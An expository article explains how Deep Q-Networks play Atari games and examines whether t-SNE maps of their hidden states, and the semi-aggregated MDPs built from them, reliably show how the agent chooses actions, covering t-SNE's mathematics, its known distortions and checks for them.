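# t-SNE maps of Deep Q-Network hidden states and the semi-aggregated MDPs built from them

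## Background: Deep Q-Networks, hidden states and decision processes

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play video games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. It estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and the *agent*, the program that plays the game, takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained DQNs on 49 Atari 2600 games. The agent scored above 75% on 29 of them, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of a professional games tester.

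A trained Deep Q-Network is a long list of numbers, and reading them does not explain why the agent moves left or right. Researchers recorded the activity inside the network during play and drew it as a map, with one point for each moment of a game. A group at the Technion in Haifa then clustered the points and joined the clusters into a small graph of situations and the courses of action that lead from one to the next. These pictures are fairly easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether they capture how the agent chooses its actions or only sort the positions it gets into.

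The idea of mapping a decision process is older than the DQN. *Learning Embedded Maps of Markov Processes* (Engel and Mannor, 2001) presented an algorithm that maps the states of a process according to how the process moves between them. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the DQN in *Nature* and included a first map of its internal activity, made with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. In *Graying the black box*, a June 2016 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor used such maps to describe by hand how DQNs play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. Of two companion papers from the same month, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) automated the clustering, and *Deep Reinforcement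 Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) developed the resulting model more fully. In April 2017, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor merged the three papers into one long version under the title of the conference paper.

### A game as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state after each action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

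In Pong, Atari's table tennis game, for example, the agent moves a paddle up and down the right edge of the screen. It receives a reward of 1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when the ball gets past its own paddle. A state has to include the positions of the ball and both paddles, as well as the ball's direction. A single screenshot is therefore not a state, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

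A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state (or, more generally, a probability for each action). To compare policies one needs a measure of success that looks past the next reward, and the usual one is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from time $t$ to the end of the game at time $T$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, which Mnih and colleagues set to 0.99. Powers of 0.99 shrink quickly. The agent makes 15 decisions per second of play, so a point 69 decisions away, less than five seconds, counts half as much as an immediate one. A point half a minute away counts for about a hundredth.

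The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy. Mnih and colleagues traced these values through a rally in Pong. While the ball was still moving towards the agent's side, all actions had a value of about 0.7, since the agent had time to recover from any of them. Moments later, when the paddle had to go up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point. After the agent hit the ball, the values rose until the ball reached the left edge and the agent was almost certain to win the point.

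For a DQN, the *value* of a state is its highest action value. In the Pong rally, it stayed high at the moment when a wrong move would have lost the point. Value measures how good a state is. The gaps between the action values measure how much the choice of action matters there, and a map coloured by value doesn't show them.

For the best possible policy, the action values satisfy a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

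$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Given $Q^*$, an agent can play optimally by choosing the action with the largest value in each state, without looking further ahead.

### From pixels to action values

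The DQN approximates $Q^*$. An Atari screen measures 210 by 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second. The agent sees every fourth frame and repeats its last action in between. Preprocessing takes the brighter of each pixel's values in two successive frames, which removes flicker, then drops the colour and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's input is a stack of the four latest pictures, which span about a fifth of a second. The stack shows the ball's direction and speed, which the single Pong screenshot did not.

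Three convolutional layers process the stack. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. After each layer, a *rectifier* replaces negative results with zero. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 that move in steps of four pixels, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 in steps of two, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 in steps of one. The third layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers at each position, or 3,136 in total. A fully connected layer combines all of them into 512 rectified units. The output layer then computes one number for each valid action (4 to 18, depending on the game) as a weighted sum of the 512 units, with no rectifier.

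Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the Bellman relation comes closer to holding. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, the error to reduce is

$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights. Refreshing the copy only at intervals keeps the target from shifting with every update. The steps come in random batches of 32 from a memory of the latest million frames, because consecutive moments resemble one another too closely to be good training material in their original order. When a game ends, no future remains to estimate, and the target is the last reward alone. In games with several lives, the loss of a life counts as an ending during training. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with identical settings, on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of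 play.

This procedure is *model-free*, meaning that it does not require the network to predict the next screen. It also does not reward the network for sorting states into groups, so any grouping inside the network is a by-product of learning to estimate reward.

The place to look for such a by-product is the layer of 512 units. Its activations for one game state are the *hidden state*, $h(s)$, and the output layer does nothing more than this:

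$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$$

Each action has its own weights $w_a$ and constant $b_a$, which are the same in every state. The frames can therefore affect play only through these 512 numbers, and two states with the same hidden state get the same action values and the same move. The layer below still keeps a rough layout of the screen, and the layer above has at most 18 numbers, too few to show much about how the network computed them. Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give some practical support for treating the 512 units as the network's learned features. They periodically refitted the final layer by linear least squares, a classical method that depends on good features, and improved on the ordinary DQN in five Atari games. They attribute the gain to the large batches of data used in the refit.

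Later agents play Atari games far better than the DQN. Zahavy and colleagues put its score in Seaquest at about 5,000, against about 100,000 for human experts, and *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a later Atari agent, lists Seaquest scores close to 1,000,000. Researchers still train DQNs for comparison. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026), for example, largely keeps the 2015 settings, including the four frames and the discount of 0.99. The network's small size is an advantage for anyone who wants to look inside an agent. The layer sizes above add up to about 1.7 million weights, nearly all of them between the last convolutional layer and the 512 units, and the network reduces the picture to a single short vector before choosing an action. Even a network this small is not necessarily understood. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss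 (2026) call the DQN a standard testbed for methods of explanation, and point out that for deep networks in general there is no independent account of the inner workings to check an explanation against.

### Clipped rewards, blank frames and random moves

Some details of training and play affect the maps, and a reader who does not know them could mistake their effects for the agent's strategy.

Scores differ widely between Atari games, which makes it hard to train on all of them with the same settings. Mnih and colleagues therefore *clipped* the rewards during training, so that every gain counts as 1, every loss as −1, and zero stays zero. They acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell a large reward from a small one. In the Pacman game that Zahavy and colleagues studied, an ordinary brick is worth 1 point, a bonus brick 5 and an occasional bonus box 100, but each counts as 1 in training.

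Clipping also changes what a value means. In Breakout, where a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a value is a discounted count of bricks, regardless of how many points each brick is worth. In one game, Mnih and colleagues recorded a value of about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks and more than 23 once the ball had broken through to the top. No true value can exceed 100, the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every decision forever.

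A state consists of four frames, but only one exists at the start of a game, so the DQN fills the missing places with frames of zeros. The network's inputs for its first three decisions therefore contain blank frames, unlike any later in the game, and the network can distinguish these states from all others by the blanks alone.

The recordings also don't show the pure policy, because the agent plays *ε-greedily* during evaluation. It takes a random action with probability 0.05 and the action with the highest value otherwise. Mnih and colleagues adopted this to guard against overfitting, and Baram and colleagues kept the same 5% when they collected their data. At 15 decisions per second, the agent takes a random action every 1.3 seconds on average, and only about 36% of 20-decision stretches contain none.

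These draws matter more because the emulator adds no randomness of its own. Maier and colleagues describe XITARI, the emulator behind the original DQN work, as deterministic once the game, the sequence of actions and the random seed are fixed. A fully greedy agent would therefore play the same game every time it started from the same position. If recorded games start the same way and then diverge, a random move caused the difference. Baram and colleagues observe that this variation grows with the number of moves.

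### Skills and clusters

An MDP suits an agent that is learning to play, but it has too many states and steps for a person who wants to understand the play afterwards. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which allow $2^{1024}$ different settings. A game visits only a small fraction of these, but that is still far too many to draw. A five-minute game takes 4,500 decisions. Baram and colleagues call these two obstacles the size of the state space and the length of the *planning horizon*, the number of successive choices that a plan has to cover.

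*Skills*, also called *options*, shorten the horizon. A skill is a course of action that lasts several steps, and its definition has three parts: the states in which it can start, the policy that it follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state or at each time. An MDP with a fixed set of skills is a *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP). The agent chooses a skill $\sigma$, the skill runs for $k$ steps, and only then does the next choice arise. The reward for the choice is the discounted sum of what the agent collects on the way,

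$$R_s^{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} \,\right]$$

and the value of the state in which the skill ends enters with the factor $\gamma^k$, so that a slow skill pays for its slowness. Thirty small decisions can become one. The list of states, however, remains as long as before. An SMDP also presupposes that someone knows which skills the agent has, and a trained DQN comes with no such list. Its only outputs are values for single actions.

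*State aggregation* reduces the number of states by grouping similar ones into clusters and treating each cluster as one state of a coarser model, the *aggregated MDP* (AMDP). A model with twenty clusters is small enough to fit on a page. But the horizon is just as long, because the agent still acts one small step at a time. The coarser model may also lose the Markov property, because where the agent goes next can depend on where in the cluster it is or how it got there.

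Zahavy and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze that has to walk to a ball and then return. The state consists of two coordinates and a marker for whether the agent has reached the ball. An MDP shows the agent's behaviour as so many single squares and steps that it is hard to follow. Colouring the steps by skill, as in an SMDP, makes the behaviour easier to follow, but all the squares remain and the skill labels are seldom available in practice. Clustering the states by position, as in an AMDP, gives a short list of clusters, but the agent crosses the same squares on the way out and on the way back. A cluster in the middle of the maze therefore contains both journeys, and the AMDP does not show which one the agent is on.

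The two journeys overlap in space, so better clustering of the coordinates would not separate them. Separating them requires a representation that places states by what the agent is doing as well as by where it is. The Technion group proposed the *semi-aggregated MDP* (SAMDP), which uses clusters as states and skills as the moves between them. It relies on the DQN's hidden states to provide such a representation.

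## How t-SNE turns hidden states into a map, and where the map misleads

A hidden state has 512 coordinates, too many to plot directly, so the Technion group used t-SNE to map the states in two dimensions. Their conclusions about clusters, phases of a game and skills rest largely on where states lie on this map. Two states can lie close together because the DQN treats them alike or because of how t-SNE arranges points. Readers need to know what t-SNE computes to tell these cases apart.

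### From 512 numbers to two

For each of three games, Baram and colleagues collected 120,000 states in the order the agent visited them. At 15 decisions per second, that is a little over two hours of play. The data for each game form a table with 120,000 rows and 512 columns.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) first reduces the table to 50 columns. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each of the 50 new coordinates is a weighted sum of the 512 activations. Zahavy and colleagues say they use PCA because of the size of the data, but they do not report how much of the variation it preserves.

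PCA can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two states that are far apart in the 50 coordinates are at least as far apart in the hidden layer. States that nearly coincide in the 50 coordinates may still differ along the directions PCA dropped. PCA also ranks directions by variation, not by their effect on play. When two actions have almost equal values, a direction with little variation can determine which one ranks higher, and PCA may have removed that direction.

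t-SNE then reduces the 50 coordinates to two. Baram and colleagues ran it for 3,000 iterations with a *perplexity* of 30, a setting that fixes roughly how many neighbours each point attends to. For the figures in which arrows trace the agent's moves from state to state, Zahavy and colleagues used three coordinates instead of two. In both cases t-SNE works only from the distances between states. It receives no frames, scores, actions or values, so if a map coloured by value shows a pattern, the pattern did not get there through the colouring.

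### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, computes one set of affinities from the data and another from the map. It then moves the points on the map until the two sets agree as well as it can make them.

The affinities in the data come from distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between states $i$ and $j$ in the 50 coordinates, t-SNE divides the attention of state $i$ among all other states $j$:

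$$p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i} g_{ik}}, \qquad g_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

The shares add up to 1 and fall off with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$. A state at distance $3\sigma_i$ gets about a fiftieth of the share of a state at distance $\sigma_i$. Each state has its own width, and the perplexity determines it. t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ until

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\neq i} p_{j|i}\,\ln p_{j|i}\Big) = 30$$

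If 30 states had a share of 1/30 each and the rest had none, the left side would be 30. Real shares taper off, so 30 is an effective number of neighbours. The width is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so a tight group and a loose group can end up with similar affinities. The area a cluster covers on the map is therefore a poor guide to how much its hidden states vary.

State $i$ may give $j$ a larger share than it gets back, so t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of states $n$:

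$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

On the map, where state $i$ has the position $y_i$ and lies at a distance $r_{ij}$ from state $j$, the affinity has another form:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+r_{ij}^2}$$

This is the curve of Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". Its tail is much heavier than a bell curve's. At distance 3, the numerator is 0.1, while the corresponding bell-curve value, $e^{-9}$, is about 0.0001. A pair with a modest affinity in the data can therefore lie quite far apart on the map. This relieves the crowding caused by squeezing many dimensions into two, but also widens the gaps between groups.

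The quantity that t-SNE tries to make small is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The KL divergence penalises some errors more than others. If the map gives a pair only a tenth of its affinity in the data, the pair contributes $p_{ij}\ln 10$, or about 2.3 times its affinity in the data. This penalty is large for close neighbours, but the term stays near zero for two states with almost no affinity in the data, wherever the map places them. Such pairs matter only through the denominator of $q_{ij}$. Because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1, a map that places unrelated states together leaves less affinity for true neighbours.

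No formula gives the best map. t-SNE starts from some layout, usually a small random blob, and improves it step by step along the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,(y_i-y_j)}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$$

Each step moves a state towards those with which it has a higher affinity in the data than on the map, and away from the others. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, write the objective as a sum of attraction, which is smallest when all points coincide, and repulsion, which falls as points move apart. A finished map balances the two. Rotating or reflecting the map changes neither, so its axes have no meaning.

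The 120,000 states form about 7.2 billion pairs, too many to compute at every step. The Technion group used the *Barnes-Hut* approximation, which treats a distant bunch of points as a single point when computing repulsion. The usual implementation also computes affinities in the data only between each state and its 90 nearest neighbours, three times the perplexity used here.

t-SNE begins with *early exaggeration*, which multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant. The standard software uses a factor of 12 for the first 250 iterations. This pulls the points into tight clumps that can still move past one another. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran this phase on 10,000 handwritten digits, using their own settings, and found that nearly all of the clustering happened there. The later iterations mostly rearranged the result.

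### The same map from different data

Take three states, A, B and C. The squared distance from A to B is 1, and C lies at a squared distance of 4 from both. Now add 100 to each squared distance, which gives 101, 104 and 104. With $\sigma = 1$, the share that A gives to B is

$$\frac{e^{-1/2}}{e^{-1/2}+e^{-4/2}} = \frac{e^{-101/2}}{e^{-101/2}+e^{-104/2}} \approx 0.82$$

The factor $e^{-50}$ appears in every term on the right and cancels. The corresponding factor cancels for any other width, so a given perplexity leads to the same affinities, and the same maps, for both triangles. Yet in the original triangle C is twice as far from A as B is, while in the shifted, nearly equilateral one it is only $\sqrt{104/101}$, or about 1.015, times as far.

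Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove a series of theorems. They measured clustering with the *silhouette score*. Each point scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when points are hardly nearer to their own cluster than to the next. They proved that for any clustered data set there is another with, say, a hundredth of its silhouette score and the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

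They also built such an impostor for real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, each with 50 coordinates. The two maps were almost impossible to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor barely stood out from one another. The impostor kept the ranking of the distances, because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change their order. A map can therefore be right about which states are nearest to which without showing how much nearer they are.

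Zahavy and colleagues describe their map as a "compact, well-separated representation". Given this theorem, separation on the map is no evidence of separation in the hidden layer, though the hidden states may still be separated. The exact construction does not fit into a DQN. Adding a constant to all squared distances among $n$ points takes $n-1$ dimensions, which for 120,000 states means 119,999, and the hidden layer has 512. PCA also breaks the exact equality. But when Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, data with very different degrees of clustering still produced similar maps after PCA. t-SNE's insensitivity to the added constant may sometimes be useful, because random noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE then largely ignores it.

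The same property makes maps unstable when all distances are nearly equal. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can come from data sets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1%, and obtained strikingly different maps. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal. It is easy to measure whether this is true of DQN hidden states, but a map doesn't show it.

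Adding a single point can be enough to spoil a map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clean clusters. When they added a point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared, while a PCA plot hardly changed. If $n$ points all lie at a squared distance of 1 from one another, their average lies at a squared distance of just under 1/2 from each. The average therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point and takes up affinity that had held the clusters together. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. Bergam and colleagues needed more added points to disrupt a map of 2,225 BBC news articles with 1,024 coordinates each, where adding 220 halved the silhouette score. This failure seems less likely in the DQN maps, because their input has only 50 dimensions and an average point has less of an advantage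 as a nearest neighbour there.

A more practical problem is that t-SNE can hide outliers, including an agent's unusual states. However far a state lies from all others, its shares add up to 1, so it keeps a total affinity of at least $1/(2n)$ and t-SNE has to place it near other states. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large data sets, the gap between a single point and the rest of a map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or about 3.3 units, if that diameter is below one unit). In practice, they seldom saw a gap larger than 0.2 times the diameter. In 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with ordinary customers, while PCA kept most of them apart. Similarly, a game state unlike any other the agent has met, where one might expect the agent to fail, could appear at the edge of an ordinary cluster and go unnoticed.

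### When t-SNE finds the clusters, and when it misses them

These results are about inferring the structure of the data from a map. There are also proofs, more favourable to t-SNE, that if the data have clear enough clusters, the map will show them.

Linderman and Steinerberger require every pair of points in a cluster to have a certain minimum affinity, $p_{ij} \ge 1/(10\,n\,m)$ for a cluster of $m$ points. Given a small starting layout and suitable settings, early exaggeration then shrinks each cluster exponentially fast to a small ball, and two clusters are very unlikely to end up in the same place. The standard settings, an exaggeration of 12 and a step size of 200, meet the conditions up to roughly 20,000 points, but the DQN maps have 120,000. Beyond the limit, the clusters still contract, but more slowly. Their rule of thumb is that the contraction per step equals the product of the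 two settings divided by $n$, which is 2% for the DQN maps. Over 250 steps, that would shrink a cluster to less than a hundredth of its size. So if the Technion group used the standard settings, the guarantee doesn't formally cover their maps, but t-SNE may well have behaved the same way.

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) sets conditions on the distances between points in the original data. A cluster counts as visible if its points are at most half as far from one another on the map as from any point outside the cluster. With high probability, t-SNE makes all clusters visible if they are round and well separated. Roundness means that most squared distances within a cluster are at most some value $b$ and none is below $b/(1+\gamma)$. Separation means that squared distances between clusters are at least $1+\gamma\ln n$ times the larger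 of the two clusters' $b$. For random clouds of points, these conditions are loose enough that t-SNE succeeds even where the clouds overlap heavily.

Game recordings fit these conditions badly, because roundness rules out pairs of points that are much closer than the rest of their cluster. Suppose two consecutive moments of play lie at a tenth of the typical distance in their cluster. Their squared distance is then $b/100$, so $\gamma$ has to be at least 99. With 120,000 states, clusters would have to lie about 34 times as far apart as the typical distance within them, which seems implausible for a DQN's hidden states.

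Other kinds of data also fail the conditions. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found that 48% of the within-cluster pairs in a standard collection of handwritten digits fell below the minimum affinity that Linderman and Steinerberger require. They also found that none of the data sets they checked had the separation that Arora and colleagues require, for any $\gamma$ tested. t-SNE is known to do well on some of these data sets, including the digits, so the conditions are stricter than a good map requires.

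But Yang and colleagues also found five data sets where t-SNE failed to show the clusters, even though clear blocks in the similarity matrices indicated that the clusters were well defined. Two of the five are about as large as the DQN recordings: 126,701 samples from ten engines and 120,024 radar measurements of forests. For the engine data they used a perplexity of 30, the same as for the DQN maps. After 10,000 iterations, the maps of both data sets were a single diamond-shaped mass full of small fragments. Perplexities from 10 to 150 did not reveal the main clusters. Better optimization methods lowered the KL divergence without improving the maps, while a rival method's layouts showed the clusters clearly despite having a higher KL divergence. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is the objective itself and that tuning cannot fix it.

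The DQN maps do show groups, so they are not failures of this kind. The finding matters more for claims that the DQN does not distinguish states with some feature from states without it. The two sets of states may be mixed on the map but clearly separated in the 512 activations, because t-SNE can lose the distinction when it reduces the activations to two dimensions.

### Torn lines

Zahavy and colleagues chose t-SNE partly because it had a reputation for working well on data that lie on several low-dimensional *manifolds*, meaning curves or surfaces within a larger space. A played game resembles a curve because the agent moves through a sequence of hidden states, often in small steps, so a good map should show the game as a path.

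Haridas and Murray repeated an experiment of Linderman and Steinerberger, spacing 2,000 points evenly along a straight line in three dimensions and using t-SNE with a perplexity of 5 to map them into two. The map showed the line twisted and broken into many separate pieces, with breaks in different places for different starting layouts. An analyst who saw only the map would have reported clusters that don't exist in the data. When t-SNE mapped a square grid of 400 points from nine random starting layouts, two of the maps split the grid into two well-separated parts, and all nine had smaller splits.

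The KL divergence doesn't help choose between such maps. For the line, a random start reached a slightly lower (better) value than a PCA start, though the PCA start kept more of the line in one piece. An undistorted straight line scored far worse than either. Haridas and Murray trace the variety of outcomes to symmetries in the data. They show that, if two unproven conjectures hold, data that look the same in every direction from a centre have infinitely many different layouts in which attraction and repulsion balance.

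Linderman and Steinerberger attribute the tangles to the random starting layout. Clumps that form during early exaggeration join in the wrong order, and later steps cannot undo this. Stronger exaggeration recovered the line in their tests. Their rule sets the product of exaggeration and step size to about a tenth of the number of points. For 120,000 states, that is 12,000, five times the standard 2,400. The setup descriptions in both Technion papers omit the exaggeration, step size, starting layout and random seed.

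A tear in a DQN map would look like a sudden change of behaviour. The agent might move smoothly through its hidden states while its path on the map jumps from one cluster to another, and a reader could mistake the jump for the end of one skill and the start of the next. Arrows drawn on a two- or three-dimensional map follow the points, so they show the same jump. *P-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learning from instructional video, measures the length and straightness of paths on t-SNE maps, but only to describe the picture, because t-SNE does not preserve global distances, path lengths or angles. It relies on measurements in the original feature space to describe the paths themselves.

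### Neighbours in time

t-SNE never receives the order in which the agent visited the states, but the order can get in through the distances. Consecutive inputs to the DQN have three of their four pictures in common. Between two decisions, a fifteenth of a second apart, a ball or a submarine moves a little and most of the screen does not change at all. If the hidden states are as alike as the inputs, a state's nearest neighbours are the moments just before and after it in the same game. Fifteen moments on either side are enough to fill a neighbourhood of 30, and together they span two seconds of play.

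Zahavy and colleagues do not report how many of a state's neighbours come from the same stretch of play, so this remains an inference from the settings for the DQN maps. The perplexity would make the effect worse. Suppose a state has 20 near-duplicates from its own game at a squared distance of 1, and 1,000 states from similar situations in other games at a squared distance of 4, only twice as far away. To reach a perplexity of 30, t-SNE has to make the width so small that the 20 near-duplicates get about 95% of the affinity and the 1,000 states from other games share the remaining 5%.

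Researchers know this problem well from other kinds of recordings. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026), a guide to analyzing body movement, points out that moments close in time are nearly always close in state, even when the system has not returned to an earlier state. The usual remedy is a *Theiler window*, which excludes a point's immediate past and future from the search for its neighbours. *Statistics for Differential Topological Properties between Data Sets* (2024) adds that recording more often can create any number of such neighbours. By that reasoning, 120,000 states recorded at 15 per second contain far less independent information than their number suggests.

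The closest parallel is in brain imaging, where researchers also turn a long recording into a map and look for phases of a task. Billings, Saggar and colleagues (2021), in *Simplicial and topological descriptions of human brain dynamics*, note that the attraction between moments adjacent in time can lead t-SNE to overemphasize the order of recording, and they thin out their data to counter it. *Manifold learning for fMRI time-varying functional connectivity* describes a more direct test. The researchers scrambled the brain signals to remove any meaningful content, then cut them into overlapping windows, as they had with the real data. The maps still seemed to show the blocks of the task, although the only structure left in the data was the resemblance of each window to the next. Only maps of the real data brought together windows from separate blocks.

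We can use that difference to judge a DQN map. If a cluster contains states from many games, the overlap of consecutive frames cannot explain it, because states from different games are not neighbours in time. If a cluster is one stretch of one game, it may reveal little about how the DQN represents that situation. Which kind of cluster appears could depend on how far into the game its states are. Games start out alike and diverge only through the agent's random moves, so opening positions should have near-copies in many games, while late positions may have hardly any.

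There are also reasons to expect less trouble than in brain scans. A DQN's hidden state need not change smoothly, since the values of single actions can drop sharply within moments, as they did in the Pong rally when the paddle had to go up. At such points, a state may be more similar to states from other games than to those just before it. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that states from a played game are not independent samples, but they address this only when they cluster the finished map, and their adjustment favours keeping consecutive states together. If the map already places consecutive states close together, part of the agent's apparent tendency to stay within a cluster for a while comes from the method.

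### Checks to ask for

The easiest check is to rerun t-SNE with several random starts and several perplexities. Groups that persist across these runs are less likely to come from tears in a continuous path. Picking the run with the lowest KL divergence does not replace this check, as the straight line and the data sets of Yang and colleagues both show. Persistent groups can still mislead, because the near-duplicates and any exaggeration from the additive shift are the same in every run.

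For those, one has to go back to the 512 activations. One can compute a cluster's silhouette score from distances in the hidden layer to check whether its states lie closer to one another than to the next cluster. The additive shift cannot hide the result. One can also list each state's 30 nearest neighbours in the hidden layer and count how many come from other games, or from the same game more than a few seconds away. These checks matter more when the map is used as input for further computation. *Time-Lagged t-Distributed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding (t-SNE) of Molecular Simulation Trajectories* (2020), which adapts t-SNE to recordings of moving molecules, recommends it for visualization but advises caution in using its output for clustering. The Technion group used its own t-SNE output for clustering.

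If the count shows that most neighbours are neighbours in time, the remedy is to thin the recording or apply a Theiler window when computing the affinities. Keeping one state per second would leave 8,000 of the 120,000, which is also within the range that Linderman and Steinerberger's proof covers at standard settings. Thinning may lose brief events, such as the ball meeting the paddle, whereas a Theiler window keeps all the states.

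A PCA plot of the two directions with the most variation is useful alongside a t-SNE map because it doesn't stretch gaps and tends to leave outliers outside. A cluster that stands apart in both plots has good support. One that appears only in the t-SNE map may still be real, because two directions are often too few to show it. Arora and colleagues show ten overlapping clouds that PCA merges into one mass and t-SNE separates. *Spectral clustering*, a popular alternative that groups points by the links between neighbours, is a less independent check on t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that t-SNE's early phase can act as a form of spectral clustering, and they warn against using one to confirm the other.

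Another test, based on the scrambled brain scans, uses a random walk and doesn't require a DQN. The walk has as many points as the recording and steps of about the same length. It is divided into the same number of games and put through PCA and t-SNE with the same settings. Because the walk has no strategy, any islands on its map show how much structure the method produces from continuity alone.

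## Why states of similar value lie together: the Space Invaders map

The first map of a DQN's hidden states came from Space Invaders. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of enemy ships, which move sideways and downwards, gradually speeding up. Orange bunkers between the cannon and the ships block shots. After the player destroys the last ship, a new screen full of ships appears.

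Mnih and colleagues let a trained agent play for two hours of game time, or about 108,000 decisions. They ran t-SNE on the hidden states and coloured each point by the value the DQN predicted, from dark blue (lowest) to dark red (highest). The colours form patches, and screenshots beside the map for selected points give some idea of what the patches contain.

Full screens have high values because there are many ships to shoot. Nearly cleared screens also have high values, because clearing a screen brings a new one. Partly cleared screens have lower values. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a new screen has a value of 6, and on a thinned-out screen the agent needs 45 decisions, or three seconds, for each hit. With one ship left, the value is $0.99^{45}\times(1+6)$, or about 4.5. With ten ships left, the new screen is half a minute away and adds less than 0.1, so the value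 is about 1.8.

This pattern is a finding about the DQN's values, and a list of screenshots with their values would show it too. The map adds the positions of the states. Mnih and colleagues found that some screens with similar values lie close together even though they look rather different. Their explanation is that the screens differ in their bunkers, which matter little near the end of a level. They did not test this, for example by painting out the bunkers and checking whether the hidden state stays about the same.

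### Why neighbours have similar colours

Some of the smoothness in the colours follows from the way the network computes values. Each action value is $w_a\cdot h(s)+b_a$, so when we compare two states $s$ and $u$, the constant cancels:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(u,a)=w_a\cdot\big(h(s)-h(u)\big)$$

The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). If $W$ is the length of the longest weight vector of any action, then

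$$|Q(s,a)-Q(u,a)|\le W\,\|h(s)-h(u)\|,\qquad W=\max_a\|w_a\|$$

The value $V$ is the highest action value, and the best action may differ between the two states. Let $a$ be the best action in $s$. Then $V(s)=Q(s,a)$, while $V(u)$ is at least $Q(u,a)$. So $V(s)-V(u)$ is at most $Q(s,a)-Q(u,a)$, which the bound already covers. The same argument with $s$ and $u$ swapped gives

$$|V(s)-V(u)|\le W\,\|h(s)-h(u)\|$$

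If $W$ is 0.5 and two hidden states are a distance of 2 apart, their values differ by at most 1. The proof doesn't depend on training, so the inequality also holds for a network with random weights and for a trained network whose values are badly wrong. The inequality limits how abruptly the colours can change between neighbours on the map, as long as they are also neighbours in the hidden layer, which t-SNE does not always ensure.

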